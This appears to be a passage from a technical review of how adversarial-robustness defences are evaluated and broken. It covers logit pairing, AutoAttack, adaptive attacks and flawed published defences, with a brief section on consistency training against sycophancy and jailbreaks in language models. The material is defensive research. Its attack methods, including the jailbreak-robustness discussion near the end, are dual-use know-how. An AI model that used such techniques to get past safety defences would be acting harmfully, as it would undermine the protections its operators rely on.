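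The stop-gradient alone did little, and on ResNet-18 it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.5% to 45.2%. Separate batch normalisation helped more, raising the WideResNet's accuracy from 41.2% to 47.3%, and adding the stop-gradient brought it to 48.0%. So the shared-statistics problem that Xie and Yuille found on ImageNet also appears on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a budget at which they had thought mixed training was safe.

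Applying the same two changes to TRADES, along with a classification loss on adversarial images, raised ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 81.3% to 85.6%. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.54% to 48.58%, a gain of four images in 10,000. The improvement is almost all in clean accuracy, though the paper describes it as higher robustness and accuracy.

Simple feature pairing with shared batch normalisation scored five points below adversarial training on the WideResNet. The loss also adds classification on clean images, so this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The team's table for its full method covers penalty weights from 10 to 120, but not zero. On the WideResNet, accuracy under 20-step PGD rose from 48.7% at a weight of 10 to 52.2% at 100. On ResNet-18, it varied by about two points and was highest at 30.

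### The KL divergence as a penalty on logits

TRADES and ALP are closer than they look. Let Δ be the change in each logit from the clean image to the adversarial one. When the changes are small, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(p\,\Vert\,\tilde{p}\right) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\left(\Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}\right)^2, \qquad \bar{\Delta} = \sum_j p_j \Delta_j$$

This is a squared difference between logits, like ALP's penalty, except that it ignores any shift that all the logits share and weights each class by its probability. For the cat with clean logits (4, 1, 0), the exact KL divergence is 0.040 if the attack lowers the cat logit by 1 and 0.012 if it raises the airplane logit by 1. ALP's penalty is 1 in both cases.

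The weights become equal when the model gives every class the same probability. *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2021) shows a related result for distillation, which often divides all logits by a number called the temperature to bring the probabilities closer together. As the temperature rises, minimising the KL divergence increasingly amounts to matching logits. In the paper's experiments, minimising the squared difference between logits also gave higher ordinary accuracy than minimising the KL divergence, but the experiments don't show which is better against an attacker.

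Some newer robust-training losses combine a KL term with a squared-error term. *D2R* (2025) uses both to train a target network to match a guide network, arguing that the KL term corrects the shape of the output distribution and the squared error corrects its overall deviation.

### Language models

Researchers now apply the same idea to language models, pairing a plain prompt with a copy wrapped in flattery or in text designed to bypass the model's safety training (a jailbreak). *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes two versions. One trains the model to give the wrapped prompt the answer it gave to the plain one. The model generates these target answers before training starts, so the plain prompt's answer stays fixed and only the response to the wrapped prompt has to change, as with the stop-gradient in image classifiers. The other version matches the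 model's internal activations on the two prompts. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends this matching to the hidden states of the feed-forward layers and to the attention weights.

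## Tests that evaluations of defences are now expected to pass

Engstrom's team broke the released ALP model by running the same kind of attack for longer. The guide that Carlini and colleagues published in February 2019 includes this check among many others. Its nine authors include Goodfellow and Kurakin, who had proposed ALP with Kannan, and Athalye, who had helped to break it. They cite both re-evaluations of logit pairing among the papers that had exposed incorrect or incomplete evaluations. They cite Engstrom's team again when they say that attacks with very few steps need "much more thought and care". They do not cite the original ALP paper or say that the episode prompted any of their recommendations.

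The first item on their checklist is a warning not to follow it mindlessly. They considered the items neither necessary nor sufficient, since a useless defence could pass them all and Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defences at the time, did not meet every one. Even so, several items would have cast doubt on the results published for ALP, CLP and squeezing.

### Steps, step sizes and restarts

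Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of steps. If the curve is still rising at the end, the attack has not converged and needs more steps. A quicker check is to double the number of steps and see whether accuracy falls. They see no point in reporting only short attacks, because hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

As a rule of thumb, they also say that attacks on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and steps of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. The number needed grows in proportion to the budget and shrinks in proportion to the step size. Kannan and colleagues' ImageNet attack used twice that budget and twice that step size, so the same range applies to it, but they ran it for at most ten steps.

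Doubling the attack's ten steps might well have revealed the problem. Nobody has published a 20-step result for the unreleased ALP models, but one of Xie and Yuille's half-clean ImageNet models, trained without pairing, lost more than half its accuracy when the attack went from ten steps to 20.

A model can pass the doubling check and still have no robustness. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-attacked a defence from the 2019 International Conference on Machine Learning that combined several networks and trained them to differ from one another. Its developers had reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.01. Their PGD attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel starting from its original value could reach the edge of the budget only if every step went the same way. Tramèr's team strengthened the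 attack one change at a time:

| Change to the attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None (released evaluation code) | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per image | 7% |
| A different attack (Brendel and Bethge) on the remaining images | 5% |
| Several runs of that attack | 0% |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps did not lower the model's accuracy any further. An evaluator who stopped there would have reported 10% robust accuracy for a model whose true robust accuracy was zero. The Brendel–Bethge attack succeeded on the remaining images because it starts from a badly distorted image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.

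Carlini and colleagues say that earlier work found it effective to run attacks from at least ten random starting points. Ten is far too few for the CLP and logit squeezing models on MNIST, against which Mosbach's team used 10,000.

They also warn against testing a model only with the attack used to train it, since the model may have learned to resist only that attack. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues trained and tested ALP with short targeted PGD runs.

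### Raising the budget

Accuracy under attack should never rise as the budget grows. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the budget, up to budgets large enough for accuracy to reach zero. With a budget of half the pixel range, an attacker can turn every picture grey, so if accuracy is still above chance, the attack is failing.

Tramèr and colleagues found this sign in another combination of networks, whose developers reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The developers had cited the falling accuracy curve as evidence against gradient masking, although it never fell to the level of guessing. The cause was that the code took logarithms twice, which made the gradients numerically unstable. At a budget of 0.031, the developers had reported 57% accuracy. Tramèr's team reduced this to below 20% by removing those operations and switching to the margin loss, and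 to below 5% by also aiming at each wrong class in turn, with five runs for each.

Applying this test to ALP on ImageNet would probably have shown that the attack was too short. An attack that starts from the original image and takes ten steps of 2/255 cannot move any pixel by more than 20/255. Raising the budget from 20/255 to 128/255 would then change no results, and accuracy would level off above zero unless the attack had already fooled the model on every image.

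Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. An evaluator who runs longer attacks at larger budgets may see accuracy reach zero there and still overstate it at 16/255. The CIFAR-10 logit-squeezing model of Shafahi's team passed the test with no limit on the perturbation, but longer attacks at 8/255 lowered its accuracy.

### Comparing attacks image by image

If a black-box attack lowers a model's accuracy more than a white-box attack does, Carlini and colleagues treat this as strong evidence of gradient masking. ALP did not show this sign on ImageNet, where its accuracy was 46.7% under transferred attacks and 27.9% under the white-box attack.

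They recommend making the comparison for each image as well as on average. An image then counts as correct only if the model survives every attack on it. The published averages for ALP leave that figure wide open, assuming that both attacks used the same images:

| How the two attacks overlap | Accuracy under both together |
|---|---|
| Transferred attacks fool the model only on images that the white-box attack also fools | 27.9% |
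| The two attacks succeed independently of each other | 13.0% |
| Transferred attacks fool the model on every image that survives the white-box attack | 0% |

An image-by-image count would have shown which of these was closest to the truth, without any new attack.

The guide also calls for an attack that uses only the model's scores, such as SPSA, and one that uses only its predicted class. Uesato's team published SPSA in February 2018, a month before ALP appeared. On the MNIST squeezing model that Mosbach's team trained, SPSA lowered accuracy by 16 points more than the short PGD attack. By the guide's rule, this is strong evidence of masking.

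The result depends on which gradient-free attack the evaluator picks. On the CIFAR-10 squeezing model, Bandits did no more damage than short PGD, which would have looked reassuring, but Square Attack did far more.

The guide also recommends removing the part of the method that is supposed to provide robustness and attacking what remains. If the model still looks robust, the attack is probably at fault. Kannan and colleagues had in effect run this test on MNIST, where a model trained with Gaussian noise but no logit penalty still scored about 25% under PGD. Under the guide's recommendation, that result would be a reason to doubt the attack first.

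Carlini and colleagues also ask researchers to release the exact model they evaluated, because other people can't check a paper's figures on a different one. The long dispute over which ALP model Engstrom's team had attacked shows why. Releasing code also saves work. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 ICLR defences as attacking them.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein noted that even papers that tried to follow the guidelines had overstated robustness, and blamed the need to tune attacks afresh for every defence. They therefore wanted a set of attacks that needs no tuning. They cited a study of logit pairing by Mosbach and colleagues, including Hein, as evidence that PGD can fail and that its strength depends heavily on step size.

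They traced PGD's failures to two causes, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD addresses the first. A run goes as follows:

1. Begin with a step of twice the budget. At a budget of 16/255 that is 32/255, the full width of a pixel's allowed range.
2. At fixed checkpoints, review progress. In a 100-step run these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Halve it also if the best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint and the step size did not change there.
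4. After halving, go back to the best image found so far and continue from it.

Each step also carries over part of the previous one. Large early steps explore the whole budget, and small later steps refine the best result. At a budget of 16/255, Auto-PGD must halve its step size four times to get down to the 2/255 that Kannan and colleagues used throughout, which it can do at step 70 at the earliest.

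Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It lost mainly on models that mask their gradients, where PGD with a constant step size of twice the perturbation budget worked best. Mosbach's team had also needed unusually large steps on MNIST.

To replace the cross-entropy loss, they proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

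$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the margin, and the denominator is the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. For the photograph of a cat with logits 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0, the loss is −1/3. For the altered copy, with logits 1.2, 1.9 and −1.0, the loss is +0.24. A positive value always means a wrong answer. Multiplying all the logits by ten or adding 5 to each does not change either value.

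This removes one way that small logits can send an attack in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of two models whose logits differ only by a factor of 20, PGD on cross-entropy moved the same pixel in opposite directions, but PGD on DLR brightens it for both.

AutoAttack combines Auto-PGD with two existing attacks. FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and Square Attack uses no gradients. The last column shows the most by which each attack's accuracy exceeded that of the best attack on the same model, over all the models that Croce and Hein tested:

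| Attack | Settings | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | One run of 100 steps, any wrong class | 89 points |
| Auto-PGD on DLR | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | Under 12 points |
| FAB | 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes | 59 points |
| Square Attack | One run of 5,000 queries | 70 points |

An image counts as correctly classified only if the model withstands all four attacks. This matters even when one attack is clearly the best, because the others may succeed on images where it fails.

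Of the 49 models without randomness tested with AutoAttack, 13 scored more than ten points below their published accuracy, eight of them more than 30 points below. Mądry's CIFAR-10 model lost three points. Only one model did not lose accuracy, and its result was within 0.03 points of the published figure. Its developers had attacked it with 180 runs of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image, while AutoAttack takes about 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

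The collection included no model trained with ALP, CLP or squeezing. AutoAttack would very likely have shown that the squeezing models were not robust, since Square Attack alone had already done so, though with up to 20,000 queries.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the strongest possible attack, and one of their own results supports this. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps as the input changes. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 18.5%, but Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten restarts reduced it to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

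*RobustBench* (2020) made such scores comparable by collecting models in a public ranking. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), it had more than 120 models by then and listed each one's accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known from any attack. The second figure can be updated when a better attack is found, without changing the standard test. In 2026, *VanillaBench* still called RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticised it for lacking ordinarily trained models, which would show how much clean accuracy the robust ones lose.

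### Attacks designed for one defence

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no fixed set of attacks is enough to evaluate defences, because for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. Researchers can do this unintentionally. If they keep only the training methods that score well on a standard test, they will also keep methods that pass it without making the model robust. An evaluator therefore has to study how a defence works and build an attack specifically for it, known as an adaptive attack.

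By 2020, most researchers accepted in principle that defences should be tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr's team found such attacks in almost no defence papers in 2017, in a third of those in 2018 and in nearly all by 2020. Yet the team broke all 13 defences it examined, using tools it said were already well known. The developers had often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without considering whether it suited the new one.

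Logit pairing changes the training loss, and for any defence that does so, their first hypothesis is always that attacks on the standard cross-entropy loss will work badly. Their example is a network that turns an image into a list of features and picks the class whose fixed reference point is nearest. Its largest logit tended to be near 0 and the others near −200. Dividing the logits by a constant reduced accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. When the attack instead moved the features directly towards the reference point of each wrong class, accuracy dropped below 0.5%.

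But that defence doesn't show that a custom attack was necessary. Croce and Hein attacked a model trained with the same method, and AutoAttack cut its accuracy to zero. Auto-PGD left accuracy at 89.5% with the cross-entropy loss and 0.0% with the scale-invariant DLR loss, so changing the loss was enough.

The better argument for custom attacks is that AutoAttack can't handle some defences. It searches only for wrong answers, so it can't take into account a detector that rejects suspicious images. Tramèr and colleagues broke a defence with such a detector, which rejects an image if random noise changes the model's output too much or if an attack needs too many steps to change the answer. A typical adversarial example fails one of these tests because it is either too close to the boundary between classes or too far from it. The researchers made an adversarial example that the model classified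 with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point that passed both tests. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the detector rejected none of the altered images.

AutoAttack can fall short even where it applies. Tramèr's team and the AutoAttack team attacked four of the same defences, and Tramèr's team reported that AutoAttack only partly succeeded on two that they had broken completely.

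The result of a custom attack depends on the attacker's skill, so two defences attacked by different people are hard to compare. There is also no clear point at which to stop. For one defence that kept some robustness, Tramèr's team justified stopping partly because 200 steps and ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point. Standard tests give every model a comparable score, and custom attacks complement them by checking whether that score is far too high.

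### Finding out why an attack failed

Other researchers have looked for ways to detect a faulty attack without first finding a better one. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) divides the faults into two groups, those caused by the model's loss surface and those caused by the way the attack searches it. One easily missed search fault is that many PGD programs return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model.

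Suppose the margin for an attacked image is 0.4 at the start, −0.2 at step 7 and 0.1 at step 10. The model misclassifies the image at step 7, but the program returns the image from step 10, so the evaluator counts the model as correct. The proposed indicator equals 1 for any image where this happens, so its average over the test set is the amount of accuracy the fault has added. Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most widely used Python libraries for such attacks, all had this flaw.

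AutoAttack has a related problem when researchers use it to make images for a transfer attack. If it can't fool the substitute model, it returns the original image. Researchers then test the target model on an unaltered image, although an altered one that almost fooled the substitute might have fooled the target.

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes testing the attack on a problem with a known answer. The evaluator replaces the defended network's final layer with a two-class one, trained so that the original image belongs to one class and some image within the perturbation budget belongs to the other. An adversarial example therefore exists, and an attack that can't find it is too weak to support any claim about the original model.

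The main difficulty in judging the 27.9% is that the attack may have failed because the model was robust or because the attack was weak. On the modified network, only a weak attack can explain a failure. An attack that succeeds there may still be too weak for the original model, whose adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted one.

### Recent repeats of the error

Flawed evaluations still get through peer review at leading conferences. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, described a defence accepted at one of the main computer security conferences. Its developers claimed more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where no classifier can exceed about 10%. They also reported 94% accuracy under attack and 83% without one. An attacker can always leave the image unchanged, so accuracy can't be higher under attack in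 a correct evaluation.

The fault was in the developers' code, which used an approximate gradient in the wrong place. Athalye's team had introduced this technique for components without a usable gradient. Carlini removed the approximation by changing one line, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers then added a component that their paper had not described. This time the code lacked an approximate gradient where the attack needed one, and changing one line broke the defence again. A third version, with about 300 lines of changes, failed when he disabled a single line.

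The same conference had accepted a similar paper in 2023. The reported attack success rate was only about 30% with a budget of 2.5, even though pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a budget of 1 lets an attacker replace any picture with any other.

These two papers show that published guidance was not enough to prevent such errors, since the 2019 guide had explained why accuracy at a budget of 0.5 can't be better than guessing. They don't show how common the errors are, because Carlini picked papers whose errors were so obvious. He suspects that reviewers underestimate how hard it is to defend against adversarial examples and so don't ask an expert to check.

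The problem with the ALP paper's evaluation was harder to detect. An accuracy of 27.9% at 16/255 is possible, and the white-box attack reduced accuracy more than the black-box one, as it should. A reviewer could have seen from the settings that the attack was short, but would have had to run a longer one to learn how much that mattered. The same difficulty arises with defences for language models, where a low attack success rate with known jailbreak prompts is weak evidence of how well a defence would resist prompts written specifically for it.
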